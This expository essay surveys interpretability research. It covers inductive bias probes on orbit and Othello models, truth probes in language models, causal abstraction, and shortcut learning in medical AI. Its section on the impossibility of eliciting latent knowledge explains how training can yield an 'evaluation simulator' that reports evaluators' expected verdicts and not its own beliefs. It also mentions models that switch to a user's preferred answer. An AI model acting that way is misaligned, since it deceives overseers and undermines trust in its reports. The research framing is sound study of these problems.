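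A transformer with 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) learned to predict planets' next positions from ten million simulated sequences, each following up to ten planets around a sun. Its predictions were almost perfect in solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

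This network has a "world model" in the broad sense, since it contains information that predicts how the planets will move. Vafa and colleagues use the term more narrowly. For them, a world model sorts inputs by their underlying state, which for an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They ask whether the network relies on that state when it learns something new.

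In their test, called an inductive bias probe, researchers give the network a small new task and see how it generalises from a few examples. Many rules fit those examples, a point that also lies behind the no-free-lunch theorem, so the rule the network falls back on reveals its bias. Unlike the probes defined earlier, this one doesn't read anything off the network's internal activity.

A simple case involves a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it at position 2. The procedure is:

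1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Ask for the labels of new sequences.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of examples.

A network that relies on position should give two sequences the same label whenever they end in the same place. It should also often give different labels to sequences that end in different places. The test scores the two separately because a network could get a perfect score on the first by giving every sequence the same label. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would score.

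All the networks in the study had learned to predict legal moves along the line without error. However, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, while the LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Two systems can therefore perform perfectly on their original task and still differ in how much they rely on the underlying state.

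For the orbits, the new tasks were simple functions of the masses, positions and velocities. The transformer again did poorly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. To see what law they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the predictions and got five different false laws. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. For a simple method that was given the true state, symbolic regression found Newton's law in all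 five samples.

The results show that whatever the network had used to predict positions so well did not carry over to forces. But they are not enough to conclude that the network contained five laws of gravity, because all five samples came from a single network trained on forces, and a program that has to fit a formula to badly wrong predictions may well return a different one each time.

The same work includes a small test of three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received the path of a planet and the size of the force at ten of 450 moments, and had to fill in the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, although the text these models learned from contains much physics. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

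### Forces from two positions, ellipses from a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin like a word. Training starts by giving every word an unrelated random code, so the initial codes don't show that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, the codes reflected the order of the bins only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates off the codes, they got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can hardly work out a force that depends on distance from positions this imprecise.

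They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to cope with their own small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use.

Newton's method needs only the last two positions of a planet to predict the next one. For example, say a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at the centre, in units where its speed and the pull of gravity are both 1. We record its position every 0.2 units of time. It was at (0.98, −0.20) and is now at (1, 0). At constant velocity, it would next be at (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by about 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which puts it at (0.98, 0.20), where it actually goes. Kepler's method fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along it, so a longer history improves its predictions.

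Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes to look for both sets of quantities. For Newton's method these were the size and direction of the force. For Kepler's they were the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that describes its shape and orientation.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

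The networks with longer histories contained more accurate ellipses and made better predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects an estimate from two positions far more than a curve fitted to a hundred. So anyone who chose between the networks by their track records would have picked the less Newtonian one.

These results don't overturn those of Vafa and colleagues. The newer networks were trained on a single planet and a sun whose pull never changed, so they didn't have to infer any masses. The researchers also looked for forces in the network's activity but didn't test whether it would rely on them in a new task, and a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

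Still, the table makes it harder to say that lasting success requires one particular match with the world. Planets follow ellipses and gravity pulls on them, so both kinds of network have internal quantities that match something real. The difference would matter under a distribution shift, such as a second star passing through. An ellipse fitted to the past would no longer predict a planet's path, whereas a method based on forces could in principle add the new star's pull. Liu and colleagues suspect that only Newtonian networks could cope with such radically new conditions, but they didn't test this.

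### Enough of the board to find legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT and used probes to recover the board from its activity. The following year, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a much simpler probe worked if they labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, which suited the network better than labelling it black or white.

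Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict moves builds a model of the whole board, as many people took these findings to suggest. They trained five types of network on 20 million games. After training, the move that each network rated most likely was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, but the networks did much worse on the inductive bias probe. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer trained only on the small new tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning the game had not made the network rely more on the board.

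They suspected that the networks were sorting boards by their legal moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves. Suppose it is black's turn and one row at the edge of the board is "empty, white, black, black". Changing the last disc to white makes a different board, but black still has the same legal move in that row, on the empty square.

Two results support this suspicion. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the mistaken board frequently matched those on the real one. They also split the score for telling boards apart by whether the boards had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. The other four types of network showed the same pattern.

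We would expect something like this from the result for memory, because a system can succeed without distinguishing situations that call for the same response. However, two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves a few turns later, so a network still needs to keep some information about how they differ.

In the same experiments, Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks further to predict whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the whole board. A transformer already trained on Othello got this right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one trained from scratch. It also did better at predicting whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board. The network must have kept a good deal of information about the board that it didn't need for finding the next legal move, even though it made little use of that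 information when it had only 100 examples to learn from.

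## How to show what a true-false state refers to

Networks that predict orbits or Othello moves almost perfectly can still differ in what they keep track of, so a good record leaves open what any one state stands for. To find out, researchers have to examine the state itself. A full demonstration has five steps:

1. Propose a referent.
2. Train a probe to read that referent off the system's internal activity, and test the probe on new cases.
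3. Find cases where the referent and its proxies disagree, and see which of them the state follows.
4. Change the state and watch the choice.
5. Change the world and watch the state.

### The five steps on P

Suppose the grower proposes that P stands for humid air. Someone has to make this guess, because a test can only pick out a candidate that someone has thought of.

P is a single bit, so the probe can be a tally of how often P matches the humidity. In a larger network, the information may be spread across thousands of numbers. A **linear probe** multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the air as humid if the total is above a threshold. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and moving the network's activity along that direction raises the total.

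Suppose a true-false state P is true when the air is humid and false when it isn't, on all 1,000 test days. Yesterday's watering, humid air and a high reading can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. A rule for P assigns "true" or "false" to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The records contain only two of the combinations, all present and all absent. A rule can assign either value to the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the records, including "P is true when the air is humid" and "P is true when at least two of the three are present".

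For the third step, the grower can look elsewhere for days when the candidates differ, such as foggy days without watering at the coastal greenhouse. If P is true on those days, it doesn't simply follow watering, but it could still follow either humid air or a high reading, since those occur together. Fog also dims the light, which might affect P if the controller has a light sensor.

Next, an engineer sets P to true on a dry day when Q is false, and the vent opens, as the decision rule implies. This can't help the grower choose between the candidates, because the vent would have opened no matter what P referred to.

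The grower therefore creates the six missing combinations, with ten days of each in random order. The random order makes it unlikely that anything else, such as dim light, keeps accompanying one of the three conditions. Here are some invented results:

| Watered the day before | Air | Reading | How the grower arranges it | Days with P true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Humid | High | Humidifier | 10 of 10 |
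| No | Humid | Low | Humidifier, false low signal | 0 of 10 |
| No | Dry | High | False high signal | 10 of 10 |
| Yes | Humid | Low | False low signal | 0 of 10 |
| Yes | Dry | High | Dehumidifier, false high signal | 10 of 10 |
| Yes | Dry | Low | Dehumidifier | 0 of 10 |

The rule that P is true exactly when the reading is high is the only one of the 64 that fits these results. The grower can then find where P changes by sending the controller false readings that rise from 60 to 100 per cent in small steps.

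This shows that P corresponds to the sensor reading, so the grower knows that the controller will handle fog correctly and fail when the sensor sticks. It doesn't settle whether P is about the reading or about the air that normally causes it, because that depends on what makes a referent correct.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Beckmann and Queloz (2025), describes a similar investigation of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The pattern might have stood for bridges or famous landmarks in general, so they checked that it was strongest only when the input involved this bridge. After they amplified the pattern, the model answered "the Golden Gate Bridge" when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

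The researchers varied the text and pictures the model received, but they couldn't vary the bridge itself. Their tests therefore show that the pattern follows descriptions and images of the bridge, much as P follows the reading.

### Four conditions for a belief

The Golden Gate pattern responds to a topic, but a belief has to mark a claim as true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a language model's internal state should meet to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

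**Accuracy** means that the state usually marks claims correctly on subjects where we expect the model to know the answers. Accuracy alone can't identify a belief, because testers can measure it only on claims whose truth is already settled. On those claims, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, or being true and believed by most Westerners, and a probe may have found any of these instead.

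**Coherence** means that the marks fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a claim shouldn't change its mark. Testers can check this without knowing the answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the state should mark exactly one of those claims as true. But a state that marks what most Westerners believe, or what is true in some imaginary world, could be roughly coherent too. If testers check only negations, even a state that marks every claim backwards will pass. They can catch it by also checking claims joined by "and". When one part is true and the other is false, the joined claim is false, so the backwards state marks it as true despite having marked the true part as false.

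**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A state that marked whether a sentence contained the word "not" would be uniform, but it wouldn't be a belief about what the sentence described.

**Use** means that the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write. Many states that aren't beliefs also affect the output. For example, changing a state that marks a noun as plural so that it marks the noun as singular changes the verb that follows. It is also hard to predict how a belief should affect the output without knowing the model's aims, since true beliefs help a model whether it is trying to inform people or deceive them.

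Of the four, accuracy bears most directly on reference because it compares the state with the facts it supposedly represents. It doesn't test rationality, though. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since developers could give a model misleading evidence that made false beliefs reasonable. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success.

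Coherence bears on rationality because it is the consistency standard applied to a single marker. To test it, we need to know which sentences conflict, but not which are true. Use bears on both rationality and what the state refers to, since demonstrated correspondence requires that the system use the state, and a system can't choose well on the basis of its beliefs if they don't affect its choices. Uniformity is largely a practical matter, as Herrmann and Levinstein say. A model could track the truth about cities in one way and about numbers in another, but its beliefs would be much harder to read.

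None of the four conditions requires the system to respond properly to evidence. A model might meet all four because it absorbed many true sentences in training, and still ignore new information in a prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should change sensibly as it learns, but leave the question open.

### The search for a marker of truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true. The probes were very accurate, but the statements included no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein report testing these probes on common facts and their negations. Accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

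Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in the same year that linear probes carried over much better from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks their results against a baseline that uses only the wording of the statements. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the baseline got 49 per cent right. The probes got 97 per cent right on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, which wording can't explain.

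Other transfers went worse. After training on "larger than" statements, the baseline got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which number should come first, and "smaller than" reverses the order. The probe got 7 per cent right on the smaller model and 55 per cent on the larger one, so on the smaller model it had also learned something that the new wording reversed.

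*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) helps to explain the trouble with negations. The researchers trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 successive layers in which a Llama model processes text. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranks them the wrong way round.

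Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new sentences of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. We would expect this if those layers represent whether the city and the country belong together, because a match makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. By the middle layers, one direction worked for both kinds of sentence. Anyone who had looked only at an early layer would have found a probe that was accurate on sentences like those it was trained on but did not track truth.

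Probes trained on simpler statements did worse on harder ones. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these claims scored 0.82, but one trained on the same kind of claim about two cities scored only 0.57. Probes trained on one-step sums also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the drop.

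Asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting the statement, made the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one. But with this prompt, probes trained on sums worked better on simple facts.

A probe may fail on new statements because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model's activity no longer separates true from false. To tell these causes apart, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements and trained new probes on the altered versions. They added typing errors, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. In all ten models, the probes separated true from false less well as the statements became more unusual for the model. So the failure came at least partly from the models' activity, and a better choice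 of probe direction wouldn't remove it.

Some results are more encouraging. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements worked well on logical combinations of statements and on question answering. It also suggests that only capable models develop a consistent direction for truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

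The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. For the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. For the second, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies.

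A probe that marks whether a statement is true should fail to detect "lies" that are true, so this second result counts as a failure only if we wanted the probe to detect dishonesty. The researchers had to decide what the probe was supposed to detect before they could score it.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of statement together, it did well on every kind. But a probe that detects truth across many kinds of statement may not have found the state that the model uses. They tested this on a smaller Llama model by pushing its activity along different directions while it processed 1,024 factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind of statement slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, mainly where it already preferred the correct answer. The general direction slightly reduced that preference, perhaps because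 it mixed factual truth with the tendency to agree with users. The direction specific to agreeing with users reduced it even more.

Almost all such tests have a further gap, because most of these probes learn only from statements that are either true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds statements that are neither, and gives an example of a probe that could abstain but still sorted them into true and false. If a probe can return "true" or "false" for a statement that is neither, that result can't show that the internal state it reads refers to anything.

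### When several explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standard tests would leave only one explanation of a network's whole calculation. They used networks small enough to check exhaustively.

One network had two inputs and two inner layers of three neurons each. It learned to answer "yes" when exactly one input was on. There are several ways to calculate this. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. These methods use different intermediate claims, so the content of the states in between depends on the method.

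The researchers first found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole job alone. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in a part as a logical operation consistent with its activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per part, or about 45,500 in all, not counting relabellings such as swapping P for P*.

Next they started from a method and used interventions to look for it in the network. They took the value of an intermediate step from one run, inserted it into another, and checked whether the network's answer changed as the method predicted. They tried only two methods. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network. Larger networks generally had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer.

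Two explanations that predict the same response to every change in the greenhouse are equally useful for deciding whether to install the controller. Méloux and colleagues note that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. But the grower also wanted to know whether a particular state refers to "at least one input is on" or "only the first input is on", and interventions on the state didn't settle that here. Interventions rule out some interpretations but still leave more than one.

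The matching can also become too easy. A method is a **causal abstraction** of a network if the two can be mapped so that changing a step in the method has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Researchers usually require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any method.

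Sutter and colleagues assume that different inputs always leave different patterns of activity, so a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activity and do the rest of the calculation itself. They demonstrated this on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Their maps matched a method for this task with 100 per cent accuracy in untrained language models.

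Probes carry the same danger, because a complicated probe might calculate the humidity from raw inputs that the network never combines. A linear probe can calculate less itself, but the network may not store information linearly. Repeating the analysis on an untrained network is a sensible check. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so a map's simplicity provides some information that a perfect score alone doesn't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid explanation but argues that other criteria are needed too. One reason is that causal abstraction gives a yes-or-no result, which is little help with explanations that are only partly right.

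### Translating activity into text

Probes can only test candidates that someone has proposed. A newer approach has a language model propose them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two models together. One turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a pattern. If the description has kept the important information, the rebuilt pattern should resemble the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as an advance on earlier tools, whose complex outputs people still had to interpret.

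A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is correct. In principle, the first model could write "dry" for every pattern that stands for humid air, and the second could reverse the mistake. The rebuilt pattern would still be perfect, just as the vent still behaved perfectly when the engineer replaced P with P* and adjusted the rule. A description is therefore best treated as a proposed referent that still has to go through the other steps.

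### Reporting the weather or predicting the verdict

If we could train a system to report its beliefs honestly, we could ask it what it takes to be true. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows about things its developers can't observe.

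The main example is an AI that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The developers want it to say whether the sun was shining, but they see the same reports and have no measurement of sunshine. They can reward only answers that match their own best judgement.

Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. An honest answer can be wrong, as when a referee trusts a linesman's mistaken report. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This makes it natural to reward true answers in the hope of getting an honest system.

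To see what can go wrong, suppose the developers judge that the sun was shining whenever the report shows no rain. In 1,000 days of training, this judgement is always right. Two systems could then learn to answer perfectly:

- The honest reporter uses all the measurements to work out whether the sun was shining, and reports its best guess.
- The evaluation simulator works out what the developers will judge to be correct, and reports that.

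Both systems score 1,000 out of 1,000. Then, on a dry but overcast day, both infer from the low temperature that the sun wasn't shining. The honest reporter says that it wasn't, but the simulator says that it was, because the developers will see that there was no rain.

The impossibility theorem generalises this. It covers training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes but would make some under other conditions. It also assumes that the training is **indifferent**, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any system that chooses the best answers under the training conditions. The proof runs as follows:

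1. During training, the evaluator's verdict always agrees with what is most likely true. The goals "say what is most likely true" and "match the verdict" therefore reward the same answers.
2. Consider a system that understands the weather perfectly and tries to match the verdict under all conditions. It gives the best possible answers throughout training.
3. Because the training is indifferent, it may produce this system.
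4. Under conditions where the evaluator would be wrong, the system repeats the evaluator's mistake, although its own beliefs favour another answer. It is therefore dishonest.

The problem is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes *during* training. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 days are dry and overcast, and the developers always judge them sunny. The honest reporter now scores 950, while the simulator still scores 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every system that is fully capable, as measured by the training reward, is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because no system can learn to predict them, so honest answers may still score best.

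The simulator's beliefs about the weather are as good as the honest reporter's, and it chooses answers that serve its own goal well. So a system can be rational by all three standards and still give reports that don't reveal what it believes.

The theorem shows that indifferent training may produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. Real training may also favour some systems over others that score equally well. If it favours simpler ones, for instance, it might produce the honest reporter, which doesn't need to work out what the developers will think. Nobody has shown that this happens reliably.

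The result also doesn't cover training that uses information from inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such information as feedback. A probe trained on the developers' judgements wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because it may learn to read off the predicted verdict instead of the sunshine, since the two always agree in the training data. Interventions could help if researchers have found the state that tracks sunshine, because they can change it and ask the question again. The honest reporter's answer should then change, while the simulator's should stay the same because the developers' verdict depends on the rain. But to find that state, the researchers would need some days on which sunshine and the verdict differ, and someone would have to know which days those were.

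Finally, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that a question refers unambiguously to one of them. This assumes what the grower didn't know about P. If nothing in the system corresponds to sunshine, it isn't clear what an honest answer about sunshine would be.

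## Systems that worked before anyone knew what they were tracking

People usually ask what a system is tracking only after it has started to work. They may find that it tracks a proxy or a quantity that nobody had connected with the task, or they may not find an answer. Cases from medicine and chess show all three outcomes.

### Proxies exposed

A hospital that can't admit everyone with pneumonia wants to know which patients are most likely to die. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) describes a model that learned to predict this from the records of 14,199 patients. The model gave each fact about a patient a separate score and added them up, so anyone could see how much each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), Rich Caruana and colleagues had found that models of this general type can compete with neural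 networks when the inputs are meaningful and there aren't too many of them.

The model had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors know that asthma raises the risk. The patients with asthma had done better because hospitals treated them aggressively. If a hospital had used the model without examining what it had learned, patients with asthma would have lost their priority.

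This could happen even if every prediction were accurate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary treatment, compared with 11 per cent of other patients. Intensive treatment cuts the rate for asthma patients to 8 per cent. If the hospital always treats them intensively, its records show death rates of 8 and 11 per cent, and the model predicts both correctly. The hospital then starts admitting patients with the highest predicted risk first. Patients with asthma now come last, lose their intensive treatment and die at a rate of 20 per cent, which is 12 more deaths per 100 patients than before.

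In this case, the asthma input is known to stand for a history of asthma, and its correlation with survival was real. The error is in the decision rule, which treats a low death rate under intensive treatment as a reason to withhold that treatment. A longer track record wouldn't have revealed this error while patients kept getting intensive treatment, because the treatment changes only when the rule is used.

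The model's estimates were reasonable given the evidence in the records. But the admission rule fails to serve the hospital's goals, and doctors who knew why asthma patients survived could see this without new data.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests adding a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model, which would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. In this example, a record of each patient's treatment might be enough. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a simpler repair: researchers edited a model of this type so that asthma had no effect on the prediction. They considered this a cautious change, since one could argue that asthma should raise the predicted risk. They also smoothed out a sudden rise of 4.89 per cent in the predicted chance of death between ages 86 and 87. The age input also has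 an obvious referent, but they note that finding its true effect would take further causal experiments.

The proxies were less obvious in chest X-rays. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. The 408 X-rays showing COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore get every answer right by recognising where an image came from.

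The networks did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models did no better. The published images might have shown more visible disease, so the researchers restricted the Spanish COVID-19 cases to those in which a radiologist had noted signs of it, but the gap remained.

To see what the networks used to predict COVID-19, researchers mapped the parts of each image that most affected the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the edges of the image or the small marker that shows which side of the body is which. The researchers then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without it. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of disease by about a million for the image without COVID-19, and divided them by about 280 for the other. They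 repeated the test with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect in either image.

Testing a network at another hospital may not expose every proxy. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, about as well at new hospitals as at the original ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex to improve its predictions at both without detecting lung disease. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

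These networks used the evidence they had rationally. In the training data, the style of the marker was excellent evidence of where an image came from, and the source was enough to determine the diagnosis. The fault lay in how people had assembled the data. We should revise the judgement that the networks serve a doctor's purposes, because in an ordinary hospital the style of the marker is not evidence of who is ill.

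*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that differences in sharpness and contrast separated the two groups of images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. Three collections curated by medical professionals had no such differences. But each detector looks for one kind of proxy, so a clean result doesn't rule out others.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists similar problems, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so a network that relies on drains will do better on patients who have already been diagnosed than on those who still need a diagnosis.

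### An unexpected quantity in the blood

Blood contains loose fragments of DNA from dying cells. The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter network that can use these fragments to detect Alzheimer's disease. The trade publication GEN reported a success rate of 89 per cent for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, which rose to 97 per cent when the company combined the network with protein markers.

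Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, investigates how the network diagnoses Alzheimer's. Earlier research had linked the disease to changes in methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags on DNA. Probes could read both methylation and the length of the DNA fragments from the network's activity, but this didn't show which the diagnosis depended on. The researchers therefore split the activity into simpler features and calculated how much each contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the network's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

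They then built a much simpler model that used only length. They trained it on 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and tested it on 25 others from a separate study. It scored 0.78 on the ranking measure used for the truth probes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model based only on methylation scored 0.55, and one that combined length, methylation and estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.84. It scored only 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

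With only 25 people, these scores are very uncertain. The 95 per cent range is 0.56 to 0.95 for length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the real difference could be small.

Goodfire has much better evidence that the network's internal states track fragment length than that fragment length tracks the disease. It acknowledges that length may be predictive only because it correlates with something else, such as an artefact of how the data were collected. White blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA if a blood sample stands too long before processing. If the two groups' samples were handled differently, length could be a proxy like the markers on the X-rays. The separate test group makes this less likely, but the X-ray study showed that some proxies carry over to new hospitals. Researchers could test for this by splitting each blood sample, storing the halves for different times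 and checking whether the prediction changes.

The grower would be in a similar position if they had found that P follows the sensor reading but hadn't yet checked whether the reading follows the air. Finding fragment length therefore gives researchers something specific to test, but it isn't yet a reason to trust the network's diagnoses much more or less.

### Men's and women's eyes

In 2017 a network was able to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye specialists had not thought this possible. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) describes networks trained on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease. They scored 0.97 for predicting sex in two separate groups of 12,026 and 999 patients, on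 the same ranking measure as in the Alzheimer's study.

Nobody had yet replicated this result when Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) published *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, as they pointed out. A year later, doctors with no coding experience built a network that scored 0.93 (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*). More recently, networks trained on new photographs for *The German National Cohort* performed about as well as the earlier ones. Eye specialists still do no better than chance at telling sex from retinal photographs, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

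The network's final answer fairly clearly refers to the patient's sex, because the network learned from records of patients' sex. It is unclear which features of the eye the states leading to that answer stand for. Poplin and colleagues mapped the areas that affected the prediction and asked eye specialists to describe the maps without telling them what each network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. But the maps came from smaller networks trained separately, so they may not show what the most accurate network used. Korot and colleagues also quote the Poplin study as reporting that the maps highlighted the macula, the central area of the retina.

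The network's results give some support to the idea that it uses the macula. On 252 photographs from another hospital, it was right 78.6 per cent of the time. It was right for 85.4 per cent of patients without disease at the fovea, the centre of the macula, but only 69.4 per cent of patients with it. This comparison is observational, so other differences between the two groups may explain the gap. The network was also right on 77 per cent of 714 photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade, so part of the signal may remain when the usual structures are hard to see.

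People have found several candidates for the features behind the prediction. Korot and colleagues describe an earlier study that combined hand-picked features, such as the angles of blood vessels, and scored 0.78 on 111 photographs. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women have thinner retinas than men, even after allowing for eye length. A difference in thickness would fit a result in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, where a network scored 0.80 from photographs but 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which record depth along with much other information. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* calls the features elusive, even with the help of maps and measurements.

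A network's track record depends on what its internal states are about. For one photograph, the patient's recorded sex differed from their genetic sex, and the network's answer matched the genetic one. Korot and colleagues had to count this as an error because they were scoring the network against the records. The answer was correct if it was about genetic sex, but a single photograph can't settle whether it was, especially since the network was wrong about one in seven of the others.

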